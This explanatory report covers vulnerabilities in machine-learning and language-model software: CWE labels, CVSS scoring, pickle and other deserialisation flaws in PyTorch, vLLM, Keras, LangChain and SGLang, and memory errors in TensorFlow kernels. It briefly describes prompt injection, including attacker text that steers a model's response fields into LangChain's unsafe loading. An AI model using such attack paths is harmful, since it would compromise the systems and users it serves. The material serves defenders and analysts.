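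MITRE's list also includes types specific to generative AI. CWE-1427 covers programs that insert outside text into a prompt in a way that leaves the language model unable to tell it from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 covers programs that use a generative model's output without checking it adequately. The same attack can involve both of these and an older type. For example, if an agent puts a model's output into a system command, CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) describes the dangerous line of code, and the newer types describe how the attacker's text reached it.

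Some types are narrower versions of others. CWE-78 is a special case of CWE-77 (command injection), and CWE-770 (resource allocation without limits) is a special case of CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption). Two analysts who agree about a flaw may label it differently because one prefers the more specific type.

People who label a flaw may also disagree about which mistake in a sequence matters most. GitHub calls CVE-2025-62164 a deserialisation vulnerability in its title, but the description begins with memory corruption, which happens after vLLM has loaded the unchecked data. CWE-502 fits the loading, and CWE-787 could fit the corruption. A record can carry several labels, but anyone who counts only the first would put this flaw in just one category.

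Sometimes an analyst assigns no flaw type. NIST marked CVE-2026-56340 "NVD-CWE-noinfo", its placeholder for insufficient information. According to a fuller description in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, vLLM failed to validate certain user-supplied data, and the consequences could include memory corruption.

### Which types recur in language-model software

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, counted the CWE labels on 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found the advisories by searching for general terms such as "llm" and "embeddings", for the names of model makers, and for projects such as LangChain and vLLM. The advisories had 99 different CWE labels, of which these were the most common:

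| Label | Type of flaw | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-94 | Code injection | 24 |
| CWE-77 | Command injection | 22 |
| CWE-502 | Deserialisation of untrusted data | 22 |
| CWE-78 | Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| CWE-79 | Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) | 19 |
| CWE-22 | Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | 18 |
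| CWE-1333 | Text-matching patterns that can take extremely long to run | 14 |
| CWE-770 | Resource allocation without limits | 12 |
| CWE-400 | Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 |
| CWE-89 | SQL injection | 11 |

The five injection types account for 95 labels. Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software mostly inherits familiar weaknesses, and they found no evidence of a new class of weakness. The table supports the first claim well but is weaker evidence for the second, because GitHub's labels come from an existing list and a new kind of mistake would probably receive the closest old label. No single type is very common, and even CWE-94 appears on at most 8% of the advisories.

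To study the role of the language model, Shifat and colleagues used a list of ten risks for applications built on such models, maintained by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. They first sorted the 133 affected packages by hand and judged that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. These 84 accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16, such as the vector database Milvus, often support language models but also work without them, and accounted for 34. The remaining 33 had little to do with language models and accounted for 35.

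They then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 in the first two groups, and two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more OWASP risks. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion.

Supply-chain risk, which covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permission to act than is safe, applied to 20. Prompt injection, where input steers a model beyond its intended controls, applied to 18. Disclosure of sensitive information and unbounded consumption of resources each applied to 17, improper handling of model output to 12, poisoned data or models to 7, and weaknesses in vector storage to 1. No cases were found of the other two risks, leaked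 system prompts and misinformation.

The supply-chain figure is hard to interpret. Every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other software may depend on, so the category, read broadly, could apply to nearly all of them. The category also occurred alongside many different CWE types.

More than one risk applied in 37 of the 100 advisories. Prompt injection occurred with improper output handling ten times and with excessive agency ten times, and all three occurred together seven times. When all three occur, an attacker's text influences the model, the program fails to check the model's output, and a tool with too much power acts on it. The CWE label typically describes only the last step. Command injection was the most common CWE type that occurred with excessive agency, with eight cases under CWE-77 and five under CWE-78.

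GitHub's records have no field that indicates whether a language model is involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to search by keyword. They acknowledge that the search could miss relevant advisories and include irrelevant ones. Of the 295 advisories, 35 are for packages with little connection to language models, such as Wasmtime, which runs programs in a portable format called WebAssembly. The CWE table includes these 35 advisories.

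The advisories that the search missed may matter more. An advisory about PyTorch's numerical code that never mentions language models would not match the keywords, and GitHub's review does not cover C and C++ projects such as llama.cpp. The absence of CWE-787 from the top ten is therefore weak evidence of how common memory errors are in the lower layers of machine-learning software. The search terms also favour the projects that Shifat and colleagues named in advance.

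Within those limits, the study gives a good picture of which types of flaw recur in GitHub's advisories about language-model packages. It has no comparison group of ordinary packages, so it cannot show that injection is more common in language-model software than elsewhere. The OWASP percentages also have a sampling error, which is about eight percentage points either way for the 44% figure.

### Calculating a severity score

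CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 rated high and 9.0 or above rated critical. Most of the records above use version 3.1, whose base score depends on eight metrics. An analyst picks a value for each metric, and each value has a fixed weight.

| Choice | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
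| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), chosen separately | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth choice, scope, records whether an attack can harm something outside the security boundary of the flawed software. If scope is unchanged, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

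Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

The score is 0 if there is no impact. If scope changes, the formula for impact is different, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before it is capped at 10.

Consider a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a program. All three kinds of harm are high, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873. If the attacker can reach the program over a network, with low complexity, no login and no action by a user, then:

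Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

Now suppose that the same harm occurs only when a user opens a malicious file on their own computer. The attack vector becomes local, even if the user downloaded the file from the internet, and user interaction becomes required:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835

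Score = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8

The attacker gains exactly as much in both cases, but the first flaw is critical and the second is only high.

### Assumptions about use

An analyst can usually find out how an attacker would reach a flaw in a finished product. A library is harder to score because other developers decide where its input comes from. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, advises analysts to score a library for a reasonable worst case. People can disagree about what is reasonable, and the score will be too high for anyone who uses the library more cautiously.

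The same model-loading code can receive different severity scores depending on how the analyst assumes it is used. In April 2025 vLLM's developers warned that an earlier fix for malicious model files did not fully work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, the release that repaired the flaw in `torch.load`. OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) gives a score of 9.8, with a network attack vector and no user interaction. That fits a hosting service that automatically loads models uploaded by customers. For a researcher who downloads a model and starts vLLM by hand, the choices behind the 7.8 score are at least as accurate. A third analyst might accept the network vector but require user interaction, which gives 8.8.

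Two advisories about vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a system for moving cached model data between machines, differ in a similar way. Both describe remote code execution through unsafe deserialisation, and in both the scope changes. The March advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), has a score of 9.0, based on an attacker with low privileges on an adjacent network. The April advisory, OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025), has a score of 10.0, based on an attacker with no privileges anywhere on the network. These are separate flaws, so part of the difference may be real. The April advisory adds that vLLM installations without Mooncake are not vulnerable, but a list of alerts sorted by score would still put the flaw at the top for their operators.

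Analysts can also differ about the harm. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) concerns an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-62164. GitHub scored it 8.8, with high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and low privileges required. NixOS's tracker links that advisory to a notice with the same affected range as CVE-2026-56340, so the advisory and the CVE record very probably describe the same flaw. NIST scored CVE-2026-56340 at 7.5, with harm only to availability and no privileges required. NIST seems to have scored the crash that an attacker could certainly cause, while GitHub's score includes the memory corruption that might follow.

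Ferris argues that the 7.5 for CVE-2026-116177 understates the risk, because vLLM usually runs on expensive GPU machines that are slow to restart. CVSS lets operators adjust a base score for such circumstances. If an operator marks availability as highly important, its weight rises from 0.56 to 0.84. For a network attack that needs no login and harms only availability, the score rises from 7.5 to 9.3. If the operator instead puts a login in front of the server, as Ferris recommends for those who cannot upgrade, the "privileges required" rating becomes low and the score falls to 6.5. Databases cannot make these adjustments because they lack information about how each operator runs the software.

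Scores from different versions of CVSS also need to be treated separately. ThreatRoundup lists the llama.cpp flaw at 9.3 under version 4. The flaw's vector describes a network attack that requires no login or user action and does high harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed program. Under version 3.1, a flaw with these characteristics scores 9.8, so sorting by score alone would rank the llama.cpp flaw below an equivalent one scored under the older version.

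## Model files and messages that run code when loaded

Many of the highest severity scores for machine-learning libraries are for flaws in which a program runs an attacker's code while rebuilding Python objects from bytes in a file or network connection. These flaws are usually labelled CWE-502 (deserialisation of untrusted data), and the format is usually pickle.

### How pickle works

A pickle file contains instructions, which a small interpreter in Python's pickle module carries out in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions put a value on the stack or gather several values into a list or dictionary (a table that pairs names with values). Others look up a function or class by name and call it with values from the stack. Reading JSON, by contrast, produces only numbers, text, true-or-false values, lists and dictionaries.

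Pickle needs these calls because many objects are more than lists of values. To rebuild a date, for example, Python must call the date class with a year, a month and a day. Programmers can also define how Python rebuilds objects of their own classes. But the interpreter will call almost any function named in a file, including one that runs system commands. As CERT/CC explains, an attacker who supplies the file can therefore run arbitrary Python code.

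The calls happen during loading, so a check on the finished object comes too late to stop them. MITRE's *CWE-502*, the catalogue entry for this type of flaw, gives the example of a Python program that unpickles a login token before verifying its signature, so an attacker's code runs before the program can reject the token.

### Why machine-learning software uses it

A saved model often includes more than weights. A checkpoint, which lets a developer resume training after an interruption, may also contain the state of the training algorithm, settings and objects of the developer's own classes. Pickle can save nearly all of this in one line of code, without the developer having to design a file format. PyTorch's standard files store the numbers as raw data and use pickle to describe how they are organized.

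This was a small risk while researchers mostly opened their own or their colleagues' files. It grew when they began downloading models from public sites. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

Pickle is just as convenient for messages. A large language model may not fit on one GPU, so an inference server divides the work among several processes, sometimes on several machines, that constantly exchange Python objects. Many servers send these objects with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, documentation rarely warns of the danger.

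### Opening an untrusted file

The simplest flaws of this kind occur when a library passes a downloaded file straight to pickle. CVE-2024-3568 is an example from transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models. A function that resumes training a TensorFlow model from a checkpoint unpickled part of the checkpoint without restriction. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking checkpoint that would run code when someone resumed training from it.

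Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists versions 4.13.0 through 4.37 as affected and rates the flaw 9.6. Corgea's *Transformers Deserialization of Untrusted Data vulnerability* rates it a low 3.4. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a program cannot score below 6.0, so Corgea probably assumed much less harm.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects related to language models. They judged that 98 were specific to such software, and 54 of these involved mishandled resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. The most common mistake among the 54 was unsafe deserialisation during model loading. However, 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities came from the bug bounty platform huntr, so the proportions partly depend on what its bounty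 hunters chose to look for.

### Restricted loading and its failures

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting was meant to make pickle files safe to open. It replaces Python's pickle interpreter with one that supports fewer instructions and lets a file refer only to functions and classes on an approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors.

CVE-2025-32434, the flaw Ji'an Zhou discovered, bypassed this mode's restrictions. It was especially serious because it affected people who had tried to be careful. Zhou explains in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) that users who knew the unrestricted mode was unsafe would choose this one.

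The flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode also weakened other projects' fixes. vLLM's incomplete fix for CVE-2025-24357, a vulnerability to malicious model files, was to switch on that mode. Corgea's copy of the advisory explains that the fix therefore failed on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. An operator who installed it promptly could still have been vulnerable if they were running one of those versions.

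Zhou found a second failure, CVE-2026-24747, which became public in January 2026. The restricted interpreter did not check some instructions and sizes properly. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a malicious file could apply dictionary operations to objects that were not dictionaries, or declare more or less data than it contained. Either could corrupt memory and possibly let the attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

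That entry names the wrong package. It lists `pytorch`, a placeholder on PyPI, and gives 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 as the only affected versions. Developers install the real library as `torch`, so a scanner that relied on the entry as it stood in February 2026 would have missed every vulnerable installation of PyTorch.

PyTorch 2.6.0 also changed the default mode of `torch.load` from unrestricted pickle to the restricted mode. This is probably the more important improvement, because it protects users of programs whose developers never considered which mode to use. However, some older files contain objects that are not on the approved list, and a developer who needs to open one may turn the restriction off.

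Keras, a neural-network library often used with TensorFlow, has had a longer series of failures. A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which runs Python code written by the model's author, and saving the model also saves that code. CVE-2024-3660 covers versions before 2.13, which run this code with the application's permissions. CERT/CC warned that an attacker could add malicious code to a popular model and redistribute it.

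Version 2.13 added a safe mode that refuses to load such layers, and JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* notes that the mode is on by default. In the CERT/CC notice about CVE-2024-3660, Havrilla, Householder and colleagues list Google as "Not Affected" and add that Google considered the issue sufficiently covered in its documentation. A later section covers the wider dispute over whether a documented danger is the user's responsibility.

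At least four more CVE records describe ways around the safe mode:

- CVE-2025-1550 let a malicious model file run code without a Lambda layer, because the file's description of the model could name other Python functions to call.
- CVE-2025-8747 is a failure of the fix for CVE-2025-1550. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* explains that an attacker could misuse functions built into Keras to overwrite files, which in many cases could lead to code execution.
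- CVE-2025-9906, published in September 2025, let a model file switch off the safe mode during loading, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025).
- CVE-2026-12481, published in July 2026, concerns version 3.14.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* describes a safeguard that does not work unless the program explicitly enables safe mode.

Keras's safe mode tried to block the dangerous features of a flexible format, so each one the developers overlooked became a new vulnerability. PyTorch's approved list is a sounder design because it forbids by default anything the developers forget. But an approved list does not help when the interpreter mishandles a permitted instruction, as happened in CVE-2026-24747.

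Both modes are still much safer than unrestricted loading, because an attacker can run code only through a flaw that the user has not patched. Ordinary pickle lets anyone who can write a file include code that runs when the file is loaded.

### Unsafe messages copied between projects

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its language models. They found that it unpickled ZeroMQ messages received over a network without checking who sent them. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, by switching to JSON. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

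Researchers at Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in other inference servers. They traced much of it to copying, sometimes of whole files. SGLang's developers noted in a comment at the top of the vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both projects for its Max Server. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025.

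| Software | CVE identifier | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed; the newer default engine is unaffected |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
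| SGLang | None listed by Oligo | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed by Oligo | Had not fixed it |

The comment in SGLang's file is strong evidence that the code was copied. The evidence is weaker for the group as a whole, since two programmers could independently choose the same convenient ZeroMQ function. Whether or not the code was copied, fixing one project does not fix the others. A scanner can trace a flawed library that a project uses as a dependency, but it cannot trace a copied file this way because the file has no package name or version of its own.

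Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as critical and fixed, but OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives it a score of 8.0, which is high but not critical, and reports that vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old engine. The repair would have been invasive, and the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The flaw affects only installations that split a model across several machines in a particular way. The vulnerable machines connect to a primary machine and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker would first have to take over the primary or redirect network traffic.

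The record lists 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version, so under the OSV rules a scanner would treat every later release as safe. However, the description does not mention any later release in which the maintainers repaired or removed the old engine. An operator who upgraded but deliberately kept using that engine might therefore still be vulnerable but no longer receive a warning.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. Some of these connections may not be vulnerable, because a program can use ZeroMQ without pickle. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack, so it benefits if the problem appears widespread.

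Later records, however, support its warning about SGLang. In 2026 CERT/CC published six CVE identifiers for unsafe deserialisation in the project. Version 0.5.10 fixed the three from March. CERT/CC published two more in May, in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), and another in July, in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). When it published these last three, the maintainers had not responded to it and no patch was available. It advised operators to keep the affected services away from untrusted networks.

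SGLang's developers had started replacing pickle with msgpack by July, but pickle was still the default. The same mistake can occur in many parts of a large server, so fixing one message handler at a time leaves the others vulnerable. LMCache's critical flaw of October 2026 had the same cause.

NVIDIA kept pickle and authenticated the messages instead. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code before unpickling the message. This is a reasonable defence against outsiders on the network, who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over one machine can use its key to run code on the others. JSON and msgpack avoid that risk because their messages contain no functions to call.

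### Deserialisation without pickle

Changing the format does not always solve the problem, as CVE-2025-68664 in LangChain shows. LangChain saves its objects as JSON and marks them with a reserved key to distinguish them from ordinary data. The functions that saved the data did not check whether a user's dictionary already contained that key, so LangChain would treat a dictionary that did as one of its own objects when it read the data back.

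GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) reports that an attacker could read secrets, such as passwords for other services, from the program's environment variables, because LangChain loaded these by default. An attacker could also create certain LangChain objects, some of which open network connections or work with files on creation. LangChain already limited these objects to its own approved packages, so the attacker could not call any function they chose, which pickle allows.

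This code could be unsafe even in an application that only loaded data it had saved itself, because some of that data came from outside. A developer could easily have missed this. According to the advisory, the most common route was through extra fields in a language model's response. An attacker could influence those fields with text that the model read, and LangChain would save and reload them while streaming the response to the user.

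LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the `langchain-core` package. They also changed the loading functions to accept only a limited set of objects by default, read secrets only when the developer asks for them, and block a type of template that can run code. Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665* covers the same mistake in the JavaScript version of LangChain, which has its own fixes.

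The copies of the Python record differ in accuracy. GCVE's copy of GitHub's advisory names the right package and gives two precise version ranges. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), which OSV generated automatically from the CVE list, gives the same fixed versions but lists `langchain-core` 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7 as affected. It also lists hundreds of releases of other packages, such as `langchain-openai`. These errors probably arose because LangChain keeps all these packages in one code repository.

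### Does the label match the fault?

GitHub labelled the LangChain flaw CWE-502, which MITRE defines as deserialising untrusted data without doing enough to ensure that the result is valid. The definition fits because LangChain accepted a false object when it loaded the data. However, the main mistake was in the code that saved the data, and the label doesn't show that the repair belonged there.

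Attackers could exploit the vLLM flaw CVE-2025-62164 without bypassing PyTorch's restricted loading mode. vLLM can accept prompts as tensors instead of text, and it loaded these tensors with that mode already on. An attacker could send a sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. To convert it to an ordinary tensor, the program writes each value at its stated position. If that position lies outside the tensor, the program writes to memory it should not touch.

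PyTorch can check the positions, but it stopped doing so by default in version 2.8.0. According to OSV's copy of GitHub's advisory, vLLM did not turn the check back on. Version 0.11.1 of vLLM added it.

A safer format such as JSON would have prevented the flaw in SGLang's message handlers, because JSON cannot call functions, but it would not have prevented this vLLM flaw. Here a missing check led to a memory error, and an attacker could send the same bad positions as a list of numbers in JSON.

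The CWE-502 label is still correct under MITRE's definition, because vLLM loaded untrusted data without ensuring that the result was valid. It misleads only readers who assume that every CWE-502 flaw involves code hidden in a file. GitHub made that mistake less likely by adding three other labels, for improper input validation, out-of-bounds writes and memory errors that let an attacker choose what to write and where. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* lists GitHub as the source of all four labels.

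CVE-2026-24747 in PyTorch is also a memory error, but GitHub labelled it only CWE-502 and CWE-94 (code injection). A search by label for out-of-bounds writes would find the vLLM flaw but miss this one, so the descriptions are a better guide to these two records than the labels.

vLLM's missing check also proved difficult to repair. GitHub later published an advisory about an incomplete fix, and in 2026 another CVE record, CVE-2026-73557, described a further gap. According to a copy of that record from the security company Rapid7, the check relied on a setting shared by the whole program, so requests that arrived at the same time could interfere with it. Version 0.26.0 fixes this.

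### Safer files and scanners

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without pickle. A safetensors file begins with a list of the tensors, giving the name, number type, shape and location of each, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so developers do not have to restrict one. Programs that read safetensors or other formats without pickle can still contain ordinary parsing errors.

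The main limitation of safetensors is that it stores only tensors. Many recent models have unusual designs that existing libraries do not support, so their developers also supply Python code. A user who downloads weights in safetensors may therefore still have to run a stranger's code to use them.

File scanners are a weaker remedy, but they work on files that already exist. PickleScan, for example, reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Such scanners can miss a dangerous function that is not on their list, or a file that PyTorch can open but the scanner cannot read properly. PickleScan received several CVE identifiers in 2025 for failing to flag malicious files. These failures count as vulnerabilities because people rely on the scanner to decide which files are safe to open.

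Hugging Face scans every upload with PickleScan, the antivirus program ClamAV and tools from other companies. These scans will catch many known attacks, but a file that passes may still be unsafe.

### Code supplied with models

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined the Python code that developers supply with their models. To load such a model with the transformers library, a user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, which lets the library download and run that code with the user's permissions. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection, has a similar option.

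The researchers searched five sites for models with the relevant tag or with filenames that usually indicate custom code, and found about 45,000 repositories. On Hugging Face, the number of new ones rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

Many of the Python files in these repositories are not used to load a model, so Siddiq and colleagues traced which code a program could reach from the files that start loading. This reduced 128,487 files to 67,009, which they checked with static analysers, tools that search source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

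| Site | Repositories with custom code | Share of all repositories | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | 46.15% | 38.46% | None |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | 75.00% | 12.50% | None |

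The three right-hand columns give the share of custom-code repositories with at least one alert. An alert is not a confirmed vulnerability, and results differ widely between analysers. Bandit flagged nearly a third of OpenCSG's repositories, while CodeQL flagged one in 200.

Most of the alerts also concern minor issues. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts were for `assert`, a common Python statement that stops a program if a condition is false. About 11% were for hard-coded passwords, but many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit treats a variable with "token" in its name as a possible password, and in language-model code a token is usually a piece of text. The same confusion may explain why 98% of CodeQL's alerts on Hugging Face were for unsafe comparisons of secrets.

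Semgrep's results are more relevant to deserialisation. On Hugging Face, 65% of Semgrep's weakness labels were CWE-502, mostly because of rules that look for pickle and functions that use it. But finding a call to pickle does not show where the file comes from. If the same author wrote the code and the file, the call doesn't let the author do anything new, since the user has already agreed to run the author's code. The call becomes dangerous when an honest author's code opens a file that someone else can replace.

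Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known malware with YARA, which checks files against a collection of signatures. Most of its matches on Hugging Face were for a file format used in 3D design, and the researchers found no clear evidence of embedded malware. This is mildly reassuring, though signatures often miss new attacks.

PickleScan and three similar tools reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. Those tools mainly inspect saved model files, so their results are weak evidence that the Python code stored beside those files is safe. None of the five sites fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution to their 16 repositories before accepting it, but this would be impractical for two million repositories.

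The other sites leave much of the decision to users, some of whom misunderstand it. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 developer discussions about these options and found people who thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library load a model's metadata.

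## Memory errors and crashes in compiled code

vLLM's sparse-tensor flaw came from an old kind of mistake: the program used a position supplied by an outsider without checking that it lay inside the tensor. Memory errors and crashes with similar causes make up most of TensorFlow's 400 or so CVE records. Pickle plays no part in them. The faults are in the C++ and GPU code that does the arithmetic.

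### From a Python call to compiled code

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes three layers that a call to a TensorFlow or PyTorch function usually passes through. The top layer is a Python function, which may check its arguments or just pass them on. The next layer is a binding, which converts the Python values into C++ values and then calls a kernel, the compiled code that performs the calculation. One operation can have several kernels for different kinds of hardware.

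C++ leaves most memory-access checks to the programmer, who can easily forget one when writing a kernel or assume that the Python layer has already made it. That assumption is unsafe in TensorFlow, because Python code can call the bindings directly and skip the Python layer's checks.

A developer who passes a bad value to a kernel only crashes their own program. This becomes a security problem when an outsider can choose the value, for example by sending data to an online service. Christou and colleagues cite IBM's Watson Discovery, which uses TensorFlow. IBM warned customers that an attacker could exploit a TensorFlow flaw by sending the product a specially crafted request.

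The outsider can also supply a model. TensorFlow's security policy describes models as programs it executes, so a model's author chooses which operations run and sets many of their arguments. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes supplying a model as the more common route, since most applications do not let users call individual operations.

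### A missing bounds check in numbers

Suppose a tensor has two rows and three columns, and each number takes up four bytes. The program stores the six numbers row by row from address 1000, so they occupy addresses 1000 to 1023. Counting rows and columns from zero, the kernel finds the number in row *r* and column *c* at:

address = 1000 + 4 × (3*r* + *c*)

| Row | Column | Address | What is there |
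|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1020 | The last number in the tensor |
| 0 | 4 | 1016 | The wrong number (row 1, column 1) |
| 2 | 0 | 1024 | Memory just after the tensor |
| −1 | 0 | 988 | Memory before the tensor |

Only the first of these requests is valid. A correct check would reject the other three by requiring *r* to be 0 or 1 and *c* to be 0, 1 or 2. Without this check, a read from address 1024 returns whatever the program keeps there, and a write overwrites it. A check on the upper limits alone would still accept row −1.

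A tensor's size can also be wrong before the kernel uses any index. Many kernels stored sizes as signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes a flaw in which TensorFlow multiplied a video's frame count, height, width and number of colour channels, and the product could exceed this limit. A full HD frame has 1,080 × 1,920 × 3 = 6,220,800 values, so the product first exceeds the limit at 346 frames, when 2,152,396,800 is stored as −2,142,570,496. A twelve-second recording at 30 frames per second is long enough to cause this.

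### How the program fails

An out-of-bounds read or write may crash the program at once, but it can also go unnoticed. If the neighbouring memory belongs to the same program, the operating system may not stop the access. A read can then leak data, and a write can corrupt it.

A null pointer error occurs when code tries to use an object that does not exist. Programs represent a missing object by address zero, which operating systems normally block programs from accessing, so the program crashes. Integer division by zero also crashes it. Arch Linux's security tracker lists a TensorFlow example, CVE-2021-41218, in which the code that computes a result's shape could divide by zero.

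Another kind of crash in TensorFlow is deliberate. Its developers use a statement called `CHECK` to test a condition that must be true, such as that an argument is a single number. If the condition is false, `CHECK` aborts the whole process. This protects memory, but if the process is a server, one bad request cuts off every user. Returning an error to the caller instead would reject the request and keep the server running.

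### The mistakes behind the flaws

For *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched every code change up to 1 September 2021 in seven libraries for words related to security. The libraries were TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn, mlpack, Pandas, NumPy and SciPy. They examined the resulting 5,609 candidates by hand and counted 683 vulnerabilities, 250 of them in TensorFlow.

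| Type | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory management, including leaks and null pointers | 226 | 33% |
| Numerical, including integer overflow | 198 | 29% |
| Buffer errors, including out-of-bounds reads and writes | 96 | 14% |
| Uninitialised resources | 54 | 8% |
| Concurrency (faults in the timing of parallel work) | 47 | 7% |
| Other | 62 | 9% |

The 683 are best read as bugs that could matter for security, since many would probably not qualify for a CVE identifier. The largest group in the first row is 133 memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished with, and some of the numerical flaws only reduce precision. The study lists 36 CVEs, all for TensorFlow. That count seems incomplete, because TensorFlow already had 42 identifiers numbered 2018 to 2020.

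In their tables, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues count 112 cases of poor memory management across the seven libraries, many of them in NumPy, and 73 cases of missing validation of a tensor's properties, such as its shape. They nevertheless call missing validation the most frequent root cause, which is true within TensorFlow, where it accounts for 42 cases. Adding a check on a tensor's properties was the most common specific repair, used for 78 of the 683 flaws.

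An incorrect input check can also lead to memory errors. In one TensorFlow operation, the lowest valid value for an argument was −1, but the check also accepted lower values. An attacker could use this to read or write memory before the start of the tensor.

### What automated testing found

Fuzzing, or running a program on many malformed inputs, suits compiled code because crashes are easy to detect. It is hard, however, to produce inputs that are wrong enough to expose a fault but close enough to valid to reach the kernel.

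IvySyn, a tool built by Christou and colleagues, runs the library developers' tests until they reach a kernel, then calls that kernel repeatedly with altered values. Because C++ code declares each argument's type, the tool can alter a tensor's shape or contents while still passing a tensor. If the kernel crashes, IvySyn tries to write a short Python program that causes the same crash. If it succeeds, the fault can be triggered through functions available to Python programmers.

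| Result | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels tested | 412 | 747 |
| Kernels that crashed | 103 | 81 |
| Crashes reproduced from Python | 86 | 49 |
| of which invalid memory accesses | 26 | 33 |
| of which arithmetic exceptions | 4 | 16 |
| of which deliberate aborts | 56 | 0 |

The developers of the two libraries confirmed and fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which received 39 CVE identifiers. In *IvySyn*, a blog post about the work, Christou was surprised by how large the number was, because Google was already testing TensorFlow continuously.

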